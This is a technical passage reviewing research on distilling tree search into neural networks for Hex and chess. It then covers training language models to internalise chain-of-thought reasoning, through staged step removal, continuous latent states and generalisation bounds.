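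### Search as the teacher

Records of chess games contain the moves people chose and who won, but not the value of each possible move. A search can estimate that value, but it takes a lot of computation. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, distilled such a search for Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Their teacher was a Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move and played the move it had explored most.

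They trained one student to predict the move that the search chose and another to predict the share of simulations that went to each possible move. The second is a soft target, which shows when two moves are almost equally good. After 100,000 positions, the two students failed to predict the teacher's move about equally often, 47.0 and 47.7 per cent of the time. But the student with soft targets was 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, on which a lead of d points means an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or 57 per cent here. Its mistakes presumably fell more often on positions where the choice mattered little, a difference that the error rate doesn't measure.

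Anthony and colleagues then had the student play, and ran the search on another 300,000 positions from its games. This added 120 Elo points. The final student, using one forward pass per move, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search that had taught it.

The student could now improve its teacher. At each point in a simulation, the modified search follows the move with the highest value of

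$$\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}} + w\,\frac{\hat\pi(a\,|\,s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

Here s is the position, a is the move, n is the number of visits and r is the sum of the results of earlier simulations. The first term is the move's average result so far, and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. The third adds the student's guidance, where π̂ is the probability it gives the move. This term starts large and falls to a hundredth of its initial size after 99 visits, so the search can correct a bad initial estimate. With this guidance the search won 97 per cent of its games against the unguided version. Running the network made the search two times slower, but doubling the simulations of the unguided search produced a win rate of only 56 per cent.

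Expert iteration turns this into a loop. The student plays games to generate positions, the search finds better moves in them, and a new student trains on the results and then guides the search. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way, and *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that AlphaZero used such a loop for chess and shogi as well. The network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Training pulls the probabilities towards the search's choices and the estimate towards the result of the game. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search finds that the move wins and uses 70 per cent of its simulations on it. Training raises the move's probability, so the next search starts with it ranked near the top and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

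### ChessBench

The loop keeps replacing its teacher, so it is hard to tell how much of any one search the network has absorbed. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, kept the teacher fixed. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, holds 15.3 billion estimates of a move's chance of winning. Computing them one after another would take about 24 years.

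The largest student is a transformer with 16 layers and 270 million parameters. It receives a position and one legal move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. To choose a move, the program runs the student on every legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and picks the one with the highest expected winning chance, without simulating any replies. The table compares the student with its teacher and with two programs trained by self-play, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, each with and without search.

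| Player | Tournament Elo | Elo against bots on Lichess | Puzzles solved | Milliseconds per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 270M parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (teacher) | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% | 1,525 |
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | – | 56.1% | 4.5 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | – | 95.6% | 293 |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% | 4.3 |
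| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% | 116 |

The student is strong, but it is rated 414 points below its teacher, so its expected score against the teacher is only about 8 per cent. Their puzzle results look closer because both solve nearly all the puzzles, with the student failing on 4.6 per cent and the teacher on 0.2 per cent. The self-play networks don't fully match the strength of their searches either, since 400 simulations still add 566 points to Leela's rating and 693 to AlphaZero's.

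Against human opponents on Lichess, the student reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. This doesn't show that it is stronger than the teacher, whose rating of 2713 comes from games against bots. People and bots seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Ruoss and colleagues add that people tend to resign lost games while bots play on, and that bots may punish the student's occasional tactical blunders more severely.

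Memorising whole positions explains little of the student's performance. About 14.7 per cent of the test positions also occur in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game, but only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles start from a position in the training data. Even if the student had memorised all of those, it would still have to solve 94 per cent of the puzzles by other means. But it does depend on familiar kinds of position. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, the Elo of the smallest student, with 9 million parameters, dropped from 2054 to 1539.

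To see whether the student needs many layers, Ruoss and colleagues trained small versions with equal numbers of parameters and different depths. These solved the following shares of the puzzles:

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Depth helps up to about 16 layers but not beyond. This is consistent with the network running a few rounds of something like search in successive layers, but many other computations also need depth. The deeper networks were also narrower, and the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more serial steps. Finding out whether chess networks look ahead internally would take experiments on their activations.

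The choice of training target and positions made a large difference. With equal numbers of training examples, students that learned the values of moves or positions were over 250 Elo points stronger than one that learned only the teacher's best move. Removing duplicate positions helped even more. A student trained on positions as often as they occur in real games solved 49.9 per cent of the puzzles, while one that saw every distinct position equally often solved 83.3 per cent. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move brought no clear gain, so at this size the student, rather than the quality of the labels, seems to have limited performance.

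Two of the student's failures come from how Ruoss and colleagues set up the task. They labelled every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, whether it took three moves or thirty. In an overwhelming position, several moves therefore have the same perfect score, and the student may start one winning plan, switch to another, and sometimes end up with a draw. Its input also leaves out the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a move will draw the game by repeating a position for the third time.

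Both failures needed patches outside the network. The program treats a move that would complete a repetition as having a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the five best moves all score above 99 per cent, it uses Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect a little help from Stockfish in finishing won games.

### What the chess student saves

The measured times allow a break-even calculation that doesn't assume a network speed. The teacher's labels took 15.3 billion × 0.05 seconds, or about 766 million seconds, and the student saves 1.525 − 0.057 = 1.468 seconds per position. Dividing the two gives about 520 million positions. This is close to the number of positions that Stockfish labelled, as expected when the student's own running time is small. Assuming a player makes 40 moves per game, it amounts to 13 million games. The true figure is higher,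 because the calculation leaves out the computation used to train the student on 128 of Google's specialised chips and treats a second on any hardware as equivalent.

The student's moves are also weaker than its teacher's. Leela with 400 simulations takes about twice as long per position as the student and is 559 points stronger in the tournament. Leela without search plays about as well as the student in less than a tenth of the time. ChessBench is good evidence that a feed-forward network can approximate a search, but Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the student would make a poor chess engine.

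In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a 243-million-parameter network on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move. The new network gives a probability for every move in one forward pass. By playing the most likely move, it reached an Elo of 2347, compared with 2299 for the ChessBench student, while using about 30 times less computation. When Monroe and Chalmers ran the puzzles themselves, both networks scored 93.5 per cent. Most of the saving comes from choosing a move in one pass instead of running the network on each of roughly 20 legal moves. The rest comes from a more efficient network, which learns links between pairs of squares, such as those connecting a bishop's square directly with others on its diagonal.

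Monroe and Chalmers also describe a position that their network evaluated more accurately than a deep search did. One side had built a fortress, a defence that the opponent cannot break down despite a large material advantage. The network gave a draw a probability of 76 per cent, while Stockfish still evaluated the position as won for the stronger side after examining 11 billion positions. The game ended in a draw. This is one hand-picked example, but a long search isn't necessarily more accurate than a learned evaluation when what matters lies beyond the depth of the search.

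### Trading training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far additional training can replace search in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved them at many stages, and tested a selection of those from the 9 × 9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions per move. For the same playing strength, each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the computation needed during play about fifteenfold, until the search had shrunk to a single position.

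At that rate, cutting the computation per move by a factor of 64, the size of the search Jones used in training, takes about 34 times as much training. By the break-even formula, this reduces total computation once playing the expected number of moves with the full search would take more than about 34 times the computation of the original training run. Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, because play has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise.

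The factor of fifteen comes from one game with simple rules, on boards small enough for his best networks to play almost perfectly. The training half of the relation extends to two other small board games, Connect Four and Pentago, where *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that playing strength also grew predictably with training computation. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) extrapolates from those games to suggest that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have become stronger with the same training computation if their networks had been up to a hundred times larger, though it cautions that Go and chess may follow a different curve. A network a hundred times larger also needs roughly a hundred times as much computation per position, so in a game with a time limit its search could examine only about a hundredth as many positions.

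## Training a model to answer without its written steps

The chess student replaced a search program that ran outside the network, but when a language model writes a chain of thought, the slow method is the network itself, run many times. In internalisation, a developer retrains the model on the outcome of its own slow procedure so that it can reach the same answer in a few passes. This could eliminate many passes, since one common way of writing out the product of two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens of working and only about 19 for the answer.

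Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a formal definition. Let h_θ be a network with weights θ, and let P(h_θ) be a procedure that calls this network, for instance by having it write T tokens and returning the last one. New weights θ′ internalise the procedure if, for every input x,

$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Time}_{h_{\theta'}}(x) < \mathrm{Time}_{P(h_\theta)}(x)$$

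The fast and slow systems use networks of the same family, which distinguishes internalisation from distillation into a smaller student. The slow procedure P may call the network but not change its weights, so AlphaGo Zero's tree search counts as a slow procedure and gradient descent does not. The new weights must reproduce P's answers, including the wrong ones, but they can do so by any method, such as lookup, a parallel shortcut or hidden steps.

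A trained network is unlikely to agree with its slow version on every input, so Tsilivis and colleagues add a looser definition, under which the two systems' average losses on a given distribution differ by at most ε. Two systems can have the same average loss and still give different answers, so anyone who needs the fast model to keep the slow one's answers has to measure agreement separately, as Stanton and colleagues did for distilled students.

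### Training on final answers alone

The most direct method runs the slow, step-by-step procedure, keeps only the final answer ŷ, and trains the model to produce it from the input x by minimising −log P(ŷ | x). Yu, Xu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as "distilling System 2 into System 1", where System 2 is any technique that generates intermediate text before the answer, including sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common result. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) reports that their method lowers running costs and improves on the original model's performance. Tsilivis and colleagues describe its results on more complex reasoning problems as mixed.

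The developer chooses the slow procedure and decides which of its answers to keep. The model is trained only on those answers, so the form of the intermediate text does not matter. Because the model produces the answers itself, the method needs no solved examples, but the model is also trained on the slow procedure's mistakes. Keeping only the questions on which several runs agree would remove some of these mistakes, but probably also many of the hardest questions.

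When this training fails, the usual reason is that an answer alone contains too little information about how to reach it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, to multiply. When trained with written steps, the model was right essentially every time, even on nine-digit numbers. When trained on answers only, it got 29 per cent of four-digit products right, 1 per cent of five-digit products and no nine-digit ones. The answers came from a dataset, but a slow procedure that is always right would produce the same ones, so distilling its final answers would be the same experiment, apart from the starting weights.

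### Deleting the steps in stages

Deng and colleagues got round this failure by removing the steps gradually. They first train the model on the whole chain of thought z₁, …, z_m followed by the answer y. Then they delete tokens from the beginning of the chain, and continue training on what is left:

$$\min_\theta\; -\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$$

where s is the number of tokens deleted so far. Take 12 × 34, which long multiplication breaks into 48 + 360 = 408. The model writes all numbers with their digits reversed, so it first learns to produce 8 4 + 0 6 3 and then 8 0 4. The next stage drops the 8, the one after it drops the 4, and after six deletions the model goes straight from the question to 8 0 4. At each stage, the task differs by one token from a task the model can already do.

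Every deletion changes the loss abruptly, which made training unstable. Deng and colleagues therefore reset the optimiser at each deletion, because it keeps running statistics of past gradients that no longer apply. They also deleted a few tokens more than scheduled about 2 per cent of the time, so that the next stage would not be entirely new to the model. On seven-digit multiplication, removing either adjustment made results worse, as did deleting from the end of the chain or deleting 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8. Even at 16 tokens per pass, removing the 148 tokens of working takes more than nine passes.

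After this training, GPT-2 Small multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time without writing any steps, and ran 11 times as fast as the version that wrote them. It was trained on 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10^17 possible problems, so it cannot be looking up whole problems. But the model still writes the product one digit at a time, starting with the units. This takes about 19 forward passes, and the model may spread some of the work across them.

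*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an earlier method from Deng's group. It trained a separate network to take the question and predict the internal activations of a teacher model that writes out its steps. The method reached 97 per cent accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers but only 10 per cent with five-digit numbers.

Staged removal is less effective on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The last column of the table gives the share of the benefit from written steps that remained after the steps were removed.

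| Model | Answers only | Steps removed in stages | Written steps | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Phi-3 gained the most from written steps but kept almost none of that gain when trained to answer without them, so success with one model is weak evidence of success with another. *LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) also lists a case where removing the steps in stages did harm. A Llama model with one billion parameters scored 19.0 per cent on GSM8K after staged removal, compared with 30.9 per cent after training on answers only.

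Training can also remove more written steps than the model can do without. With eleven-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could not internalise the whole chain. A version saved partway through training, which still wrote some of the steps, was over 70 per cent accurate and four times as fast as writing the full chain. A developer can therefore stop removing steps before accuracy collapses.

### Replacing words with internal states

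Before a language model chooses a token, its last layer holds a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which the output layer computes the probabilities of all possible tokens. Writing a token discards most of that information. Coconut, a method from 2024, skips the writing and feeds the hidden state back in as the next input:

$$z_k = H_\theta(x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

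After K such states, the model writes its answer in words as usual. The developer chooses K and, more importantly, decides what the states should learn from. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, compare three options. Coconut's loss covers only the final answer. CODI also trains the hidden state just before the answer to match that of a teacher that has written out its steps. SIM-CoT, which can be added to either, gives each state its own target. During training, a second network, the decoder, has to write out the k-th step s_k from z_k alone, and the loss is

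$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\phi(s_k \mid z_k) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_K)$$

The decoder is no longer needed once training ends, so it adds nothing to the running cost. For GPT-2, Wei and colleagues report these accuracies on GSM8K and on GSM-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers:

| Training | Tokens or states per GSM8K answer | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
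|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 2.2 | 19.1% | 4.3% |
| Steps removed in stages | 2.2 | 30.1% | 5.7% |
| Coconut | 12.2 | 36.6% | 8.1% |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | 12.2 | 44.8% | 9.3% |
| CODI | 12.2 | 42.0% | 9.4% |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 12.2 | 42.6% | 9.4% |
| Written steps | 27.6 | 42.7% | 9.0% |

Continuous states perform better than staged removal here, but they use more forward passes. Each state depends on the one before, so the model may still go through the same steps in order without writing them, as SIM-CoT trains it to do. In that case, it needs fewer passes than written reasoning because one state represents a whole step that would take several tokens to write, but the procedure may be no shorter.

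A given model may not work this way. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines implicit reasoning as generating a hidden trace and then an answer that depends on it. A model that has found a shortcut might not have such a trace, even if it passes through many states. Even if a decoder can read a step from z_k, the answer may not depend on that step.

When continuous states fail, it is usually because they collapse during training. When Wei and colleagues raised the number of Coconut's states from four to five, accuracy fell as low as 12.5 per cent, below that of training on answers only. The states had become nearly identical. They still encoded numbers but almost no operators, such as plus and minus, without which the numbers are useless. With the loss on individual steps, training stayed stable at 8 and 16 states.

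LoRi, a successor from 2026, avoids pairing states with steps. Solgi and colleagues record a teacher's hidden states, in all layers, while it writes out its solutions. They use 128 examples to find a small set of directions that capture most of the variation. The student's few states then have to match the teacher's many in their mean μ and second moments C along those directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = \omega_C \,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert^2 + \omega_\mu \,\lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert^2$$

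Another term in the loss aligns the teacher and student at the point where the answer begins. On GSM8K, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained this way reached 79.3 per cent, compared with 64.1 for SIM-CoT and 76.6 for written steps. On problems with larger numbers it reached 26.1 per cent, below the 34.3 per cent for written steps. Neither μ nor C depends on the order of the teacher's states, so the part of the loss that uses them cannot teach the student the order of the steps.

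Another weakness of Coconut is that the hidden states it feeds back differ from the word embeddings a model normally receives as input. In *RuPLaR*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead feed back weighted averages of word embeddings, and set the target weights by rule. For the step 20 × 1.20 = 24, the rule puts the weight on the tokens for 20, ×, 1.20 and 24. They report an 11.1 per cent gain in accuracy over earlier methods of this kind, typically using two or three averages per problem. The rule relies on solutions that are already divided into arithmetic steps.

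### Removing the steps from modular counting

Word problems have no single correct list of intermediate results, which makes it hard to say what a model has internalised. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore turned to modular counters, such as the modulo-7 one. They compared direct training, training with written steps, and staged removal, for which they tried three orders of deletion. The table applies each to the earlier sequence 3, 5, 6, 2, with its running remainders 3, 1, 0, 2:

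| Training | What the model learns to write after the inputs |
|---|---|
| Direct | 2 |
| Written steps | 3 1 0 2 |
| Staged, from the left | 3 1 0 2, then 1 0 2, then 0 2, then 2 |
| Staged, from the right | 3 1 0 2, then 3 1 2, then 3 2, then 2 |
| Staged, with growing leaps | 3 1 0 2, then 1 2, then 0, then 2 |

In the main experiment they trained transformers with 4 layers on sequences of 15, 20 and 25 inputs. They ran each combination of task and length 30 times, with different random seeds. A run on a counter used 50,000 updates with 128 fresh sequences each, or 6.4 million sequences in all. With 25 inputs, each stage of removal therefore had 2,000 updates. For the modulo-7 counter at that length, 6.4 million sequences are again far too few for lookup to explain success on new ones. (Someone repeating this should check the number of possible sequences for each task, because an odd-or-even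 counter with 15 inputs has only 32,768.)

A run counted as successful if the model got more than 95 per cent of new sequences right. When the written steps were removed in stages, nearly every run either passed this threshold or stayed at chance level, so the share of successful runs was more informative than the average accuracy.

Direct training failed, while training with written steps succeeded. Removing the steps in stages, starting from the left, often succeeded too, even when the task was to rearrange three objects, where the order of the inputs matters. But in a comparison on the counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, removal from the left worked only about a third of the time, so a developer should expect to need several runs.

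Liu and colleagues trained transformers to track such machines without written steps, which seems to conflict with the failure of direct training here. Their networks, however, had the correct state as a training target at every position of the input. Direct training here provides only the last state, and the network has to work out the remaining structure from that.

In the same comparison, removing remainders from the right never worked. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to where the hard part of the computation falls. Once some remainders are missing, the model has to combine several inputs at once at the gap, while still doing single additions elsewhere. Each layer applies the same small network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), at every position, so the MLP has to perform both operations and select between them based on position. Removal from the left keeps the gap directly after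 the inputs, whereas removal from the right moves it at every stage.

### What the network needs in place of the steps

Tsilivis and colleagues found little sign that networks internalise a chain of 25 steps by stacking them, one per layer. Staged removal sometimes succeeded in transformers with a single layer, which cannot carry out a long chain of steps one after another. These networks must have replaced the running remainders with a parallel shortcut.

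Tsilivis and colleagues also varied the network's shape while keeping its size roughly constant. At 20 million parameters, they compared networks of 4 layers with an MLP width of 4,096, 10 layers with a width of 1,024, and 25 layers with a width of 512. On the modulo-7 counter with 25 inputs, extra width raised the success rate more than extra depth did. The 25-layer networks did not seem well suited to internalisation, even though they had one layer for each input. Tsilivis and colleagues take this as support for the view that the steps end up side by side across the network's width. This is weaker evidence than the single-layer result, because deep, narrow networks are often hard to train for other reasons.

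Among the counters from modulo 3 to modulo 17, those with a prime modulus succeeded noticeably less often. Modulo 11 and 13 were harder than 14, 15 and 16, and widening the MLP from 256 to 2,048 units helped the prime moduli less than it helped the others.

A possible reason is that a network can split a sum modulo 15 into two easier sums, modulo 3 and modulo 5. To add 11 and 8, it first adds their remainders modulo 3, which are 2 and 2, and gets 1. It then adds their remainders modulo 5, which are 1 and 3, and gets 4. The only number from 0 to 14 with those two remainders is 4, which is 19 modulo 15. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a transformer can run a counter this way with an MLP width that grows with the sum of the modulus's prime-power factors. That sum is 3 + 5 = 8 for modulus 15, but 13 for modulus 13, which is prime. They conjecture that the smaller representation is also easier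 to learn.

The paper's results fit this explanation only in part. The number 16 is a prime power, so it can't be split, and the construction needs a wider MLP for it than for 11 or 13. Yet the networks internalised the task more easily modulo 16 than modulo either of those primes. The construction also needs 5 layers for 25 inputs, but the trained networks had only 4, so they can't have been using exactly this method. Why primes are hard remains an open question.

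### Worse results on unfamiliar totals

In training, every input was equally likely. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences with mostly large inputs. For the modulo-7 counter, this raised the average input from 3 to 4.8 and the average total of 25 inputs from 75 to 120. By a rough calculation, only about a dozen of the 6.4 million training sequences would have totaled 120 or more.

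Networks that wrote their steps lost little or no accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences. Internalised networks were much less likely to exceed 95 per cent accuracy on them, even if they had done so on ordinary sequences. In example runs with the modulo-3 and modulo-4 counters, accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences fell further as the chain of thought lost more tokens. More layers helped on the odd-or-even counter but not reliably on the modulo-3 and modulo-5 counters. By the strict definition, these networks have not internalised the counter, because their answers differ from the slow procedure's on many inputs.

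Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from a change in the MLP's task. With written steps, the MLP adds one remainder and one input, and training covers all 49 combinations thoroughly. Without them, a shallow network has to reduce the sum of many inputs at once, and sequences with evenly distributed inputs provide few examples of unusual sums. They did not test this hypothesis by looking inside the networks, but it agrees with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that accuracy fell on totals that were rare or absent in training.

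Keeping the written steps available can limit the damage. Tsilivis and colleagues trained a model on a random mixture of chain lengths, with a token in the prompt that specifies how much to write. The model learned both to answer directly and to write the full chain, using the same total number of training sequences as staged removal. It did better on the unfamiliar sequences when it wrote the full chain, whereas a model trained by staged removal doesn't recover this way. Training on the mixture also means the developer doesn't have to choose a schedule for the deletions.

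### A proof for hidden parity

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove that staged removal works for one task, finding the parity of a hidden subset of bits, and the result holds for every input. The input is d random bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the k bits in the subset are ones. The learner is not given the positions of those k bits.

Learning the parity of an unknown subset of bits directly is hard because a nearly correct guess at the subset predicts the answer no better than a completely wrong one. If a learner has found 8 of the 9 relevant bits, the parity of those 8 matches the correct answer on exactly half of all inputs. Gradient descent follows averages over examples, and these averages contain almost no information about which bits to change. With 20 bits of which 9 matter, there are 167,960 possible subsets. Any method that learns from such averages has the same difficulty.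 If every label is right, a program can instead find the subset quickly by solving linear equations modulo 2, but no efficient method is known when some labels are wrong.

The written steps are the running parities z₁, …, z_k of the relevant bits. The first equals a single input bit, and each later one adds one more bit. The proof uses a simplified transformer with one layer, whose direct answer is

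$$f_w(x) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j x_j\right)$$

Here the w_j are learned attention weights, and σ is a fixed zigzag function that equals 0 at every even whole number and 1 at every odd one. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. With all the steps written, the first thing the model has to output is z₁, which is a copy of one input bit. Gradient descent moves that bit's weight to −1 and leaves the others at 0. At later positions, the model learns to combine the parity it has just written with one new bit.
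2. The developer deletes z₁, so that the first output must now be z₂. The existing weights already compute z₁, and the new target differs from it by a single bit.
3. Finding this bit is an easy problem. Suppose that a change in the weights lowers the sum by v, when it should lower it by p, the value of the new bit. The zigzag always has a slope of 1 or −1, so the squared error is exactly (v − p)² as long as v is within 1 of p. The task is then ordinary linear regression, in which each bit's contribution shows up separately.
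4. The proof shows that training stays within that range, and that after enough updates every weight is less than one half from its correct value. Rounding to whole numbers makes the weights exact.
5. Each further deletion adds one more bit in the same way. After the last stage, the k relevant bits have a weight of −1 and all the others 0.

For example, suppose only the second, fourth and fifth of five bits matter, and the input is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Over the three stages, the sum goes from −1 to −2 to −3, and the zigzag converts these values to the running parities 1, 0 and 1. The finished network counts the relevant ones and converts the count to odd or even. Removing the written steps in stages has therefore left a network that uses the grand-total shortcut, with no hidden steps replacing the written ones.

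The theorem requires a step size proportional to 1/d, a number of updates per stage proportional to d, and batches of about d³ examples, times a logarithmic factor. The total running time is polynomial in d. In an experiment with 20 bits, 9 of them relevant, training also worked without the rounding.

Direct learning is still hard despite these results, because the written steps reveal which bits matter, and whoever writes z₁ and z₂ for a training example must already know this. Tsilivis and colleagues got a similar result with an ordinary feed-forward network, using 25 bits, a hidden subset of 12, and labels that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Direct training failed, but training succeeded when the network received the running parities as extra inputs that were gradually withdrawn.

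The theorem guarantees exact answers on all inputs, whereas the trained counters became less accurate on unfamiliar ones. The two results are compatible because the network in the proof has less to learn. A grand-total shortcut selects what to add and then reduces the total. In the proof, the network learns only the selection. The fixed zigzag function σ does the reduction, and it is correct for every whole number, including totals that never occurred in training. In the experiments, the MLP also had to learn the reduction from the totals in its training data. Tsilivis and colleagues believe this difference is the main reason for the decline, but they have no proof for a network that learns both parts. If they are right, a counter with a built-in reduction should stay accurate on unfamiliar totals after its written steps are removed.

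## Whether copied answers or copied steps generalise further

A developer can train a student model on a slow teacher's answers alone or on its working as well. Copying the working looks safer, because counting models that stopped writing out their steps became less accurate on unfamiliar totals, while those that kept writing them lost little accuracy. But each written step is another chance to make a mistake, and in some experiments written reasoning also fails on new problems.

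### Familiar steps in unfamiliar problems

A problem can be new even if every step in it is familiar. If the modulo-7 counter receives 25 sixes, their total of 150 has almost certainly never occurred in training. But a student that writes running remainders only has to add 6 to each one, which it has done many times before.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) tested this advantage on a task with more varied steps. The task, called Atom-Task, applies a chain of operations to a string of Greek letters. Each operation reverses the string, swaps letters in fixed pairs, duplicates every letter, removes consecutive duplicates, or moves the first letter to the end. For example, duplicating, reversing and then swapping αγ gives ααγγ, γγαα and δδββ in turn. A student learns to write all three strings if it copies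 steps, but only the last if it copies answers.

Both kinds of student started from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Each training set contained about 5,000 operations, arranged in chains of different lengths. The students then got the following percentages of new chains right:

| Length of training chains | Student copies | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
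| 1 | Steps | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 1 | Answers | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Steps | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 | Answers | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 | Steps | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 and 5 | Answers | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

With one-step chains, the two students had nearly the same information, because the result of a single operation is also the answer. But only the student that wrote steps could apply what it had learned three times in a row. With longer chains, part of the gap may come from the amount of supervision, because a three-step chain gives three results to a student that copies steps and only one to a student that copies answers.

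In another experiment, each training set included one operation only in one-step examples. Students that wrote steps still got between 67 and 87 per cent of nine-step chains right, depending on the operation, so they could combine the operations they had learned in new ways.

### How errors add up along a chain

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a student that has learned only individual steps and has to chain them together. Let T be the number of steps, k the number of tokens written per step, and n the number of training examples for each step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the final step satisfies

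$$R_{\text{chain}} \le \frac{Bk}{\ln 2}\left[\,\sum_{i=1}^{T}\hat R_i + 2T\,\mathfrak{R} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{2T\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}\,\right]$$

Here B is the largest possible loss on a token, and R̂_i is the training loss on step i. The Gothic R (𝔯) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks being considered can fit random noise.

The factor in front comes from the minimum loss on a wrong step. If the student's top choice for a token is wrong, the student gave the right token a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that token is at least ln 2. The average loss over the k tokens of the step is then at least (ln 2)/k. A small average loss therefore means that few steps are wrong, and the chain can go wrong only if at least one step does.

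The last two terms make up the generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on the training examples and the loss on new ones. They grow as √(T/n) because a single network handles every step and learns from all nT examples. The uncertainty in its average loss per step shrinks as 1/√(nT), and adding up T steps multiplies this by T, which gives √(T/n). Analysing each step separately would give T/√n. With n fixed, the gap for 25 steps is therefore 5 times the gap for one step, instead of the 25 times that the separate analysis would give. If the total number of examples is fixed instead, longer chains leave fewer for each step, and the gap grows in proportion to T.

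The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The training examples are independent, and the examples for each step come from the same distribution as that step in the target problem.
- The current text contains everything needed for the next step.
- The student always writes its most probable token.
- The complexity of the permitted networks is limited.

If the training steps come from a different distribution, the bound has an extra term for each step. This term is the largest difference in loss that any permitted network could have between the two distributions.

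The bound is too loose to predict accuracy in practice. Since the loss cannot exceed B, the bound is informative only if the bracket is below (ln 2)/k. With 25 steps and 95 per cent confidence, getting the square-root term alone below that level takes about 7,900 examples per step if each step is one token, and about 790,000 if each is ten tokens. The Atom-Task students did well with about 5,000 examples in total. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities matter and how the gap grows with them.

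The square root also applies only to the gap. The sum of the step losses can still grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, and more data won't help if the remaining errors come from the limits of the network. Liang and colleagues construct a task in which one mistake spoils every later step. If each step has error rate p, a chain of T steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 25-step chain succeeds with probability 0.99^25, or 78 per cent. A counter does slightly better, because a second mistake occasionally cancels the first. A 95 per cent success rate over 25 steps requires about 99.8 per cent accuracy per step.

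A student that answers directly doesn't accumulate errors in this way. If it is right 90 per cent of the time on familiar problems, it is more accurate than a student with 99 per cent accuracy per step on any chain longer than ten steps. Working in steps is more accurate only if each step is very reliable, or if direct answers are much less reliable on the problems that matter.

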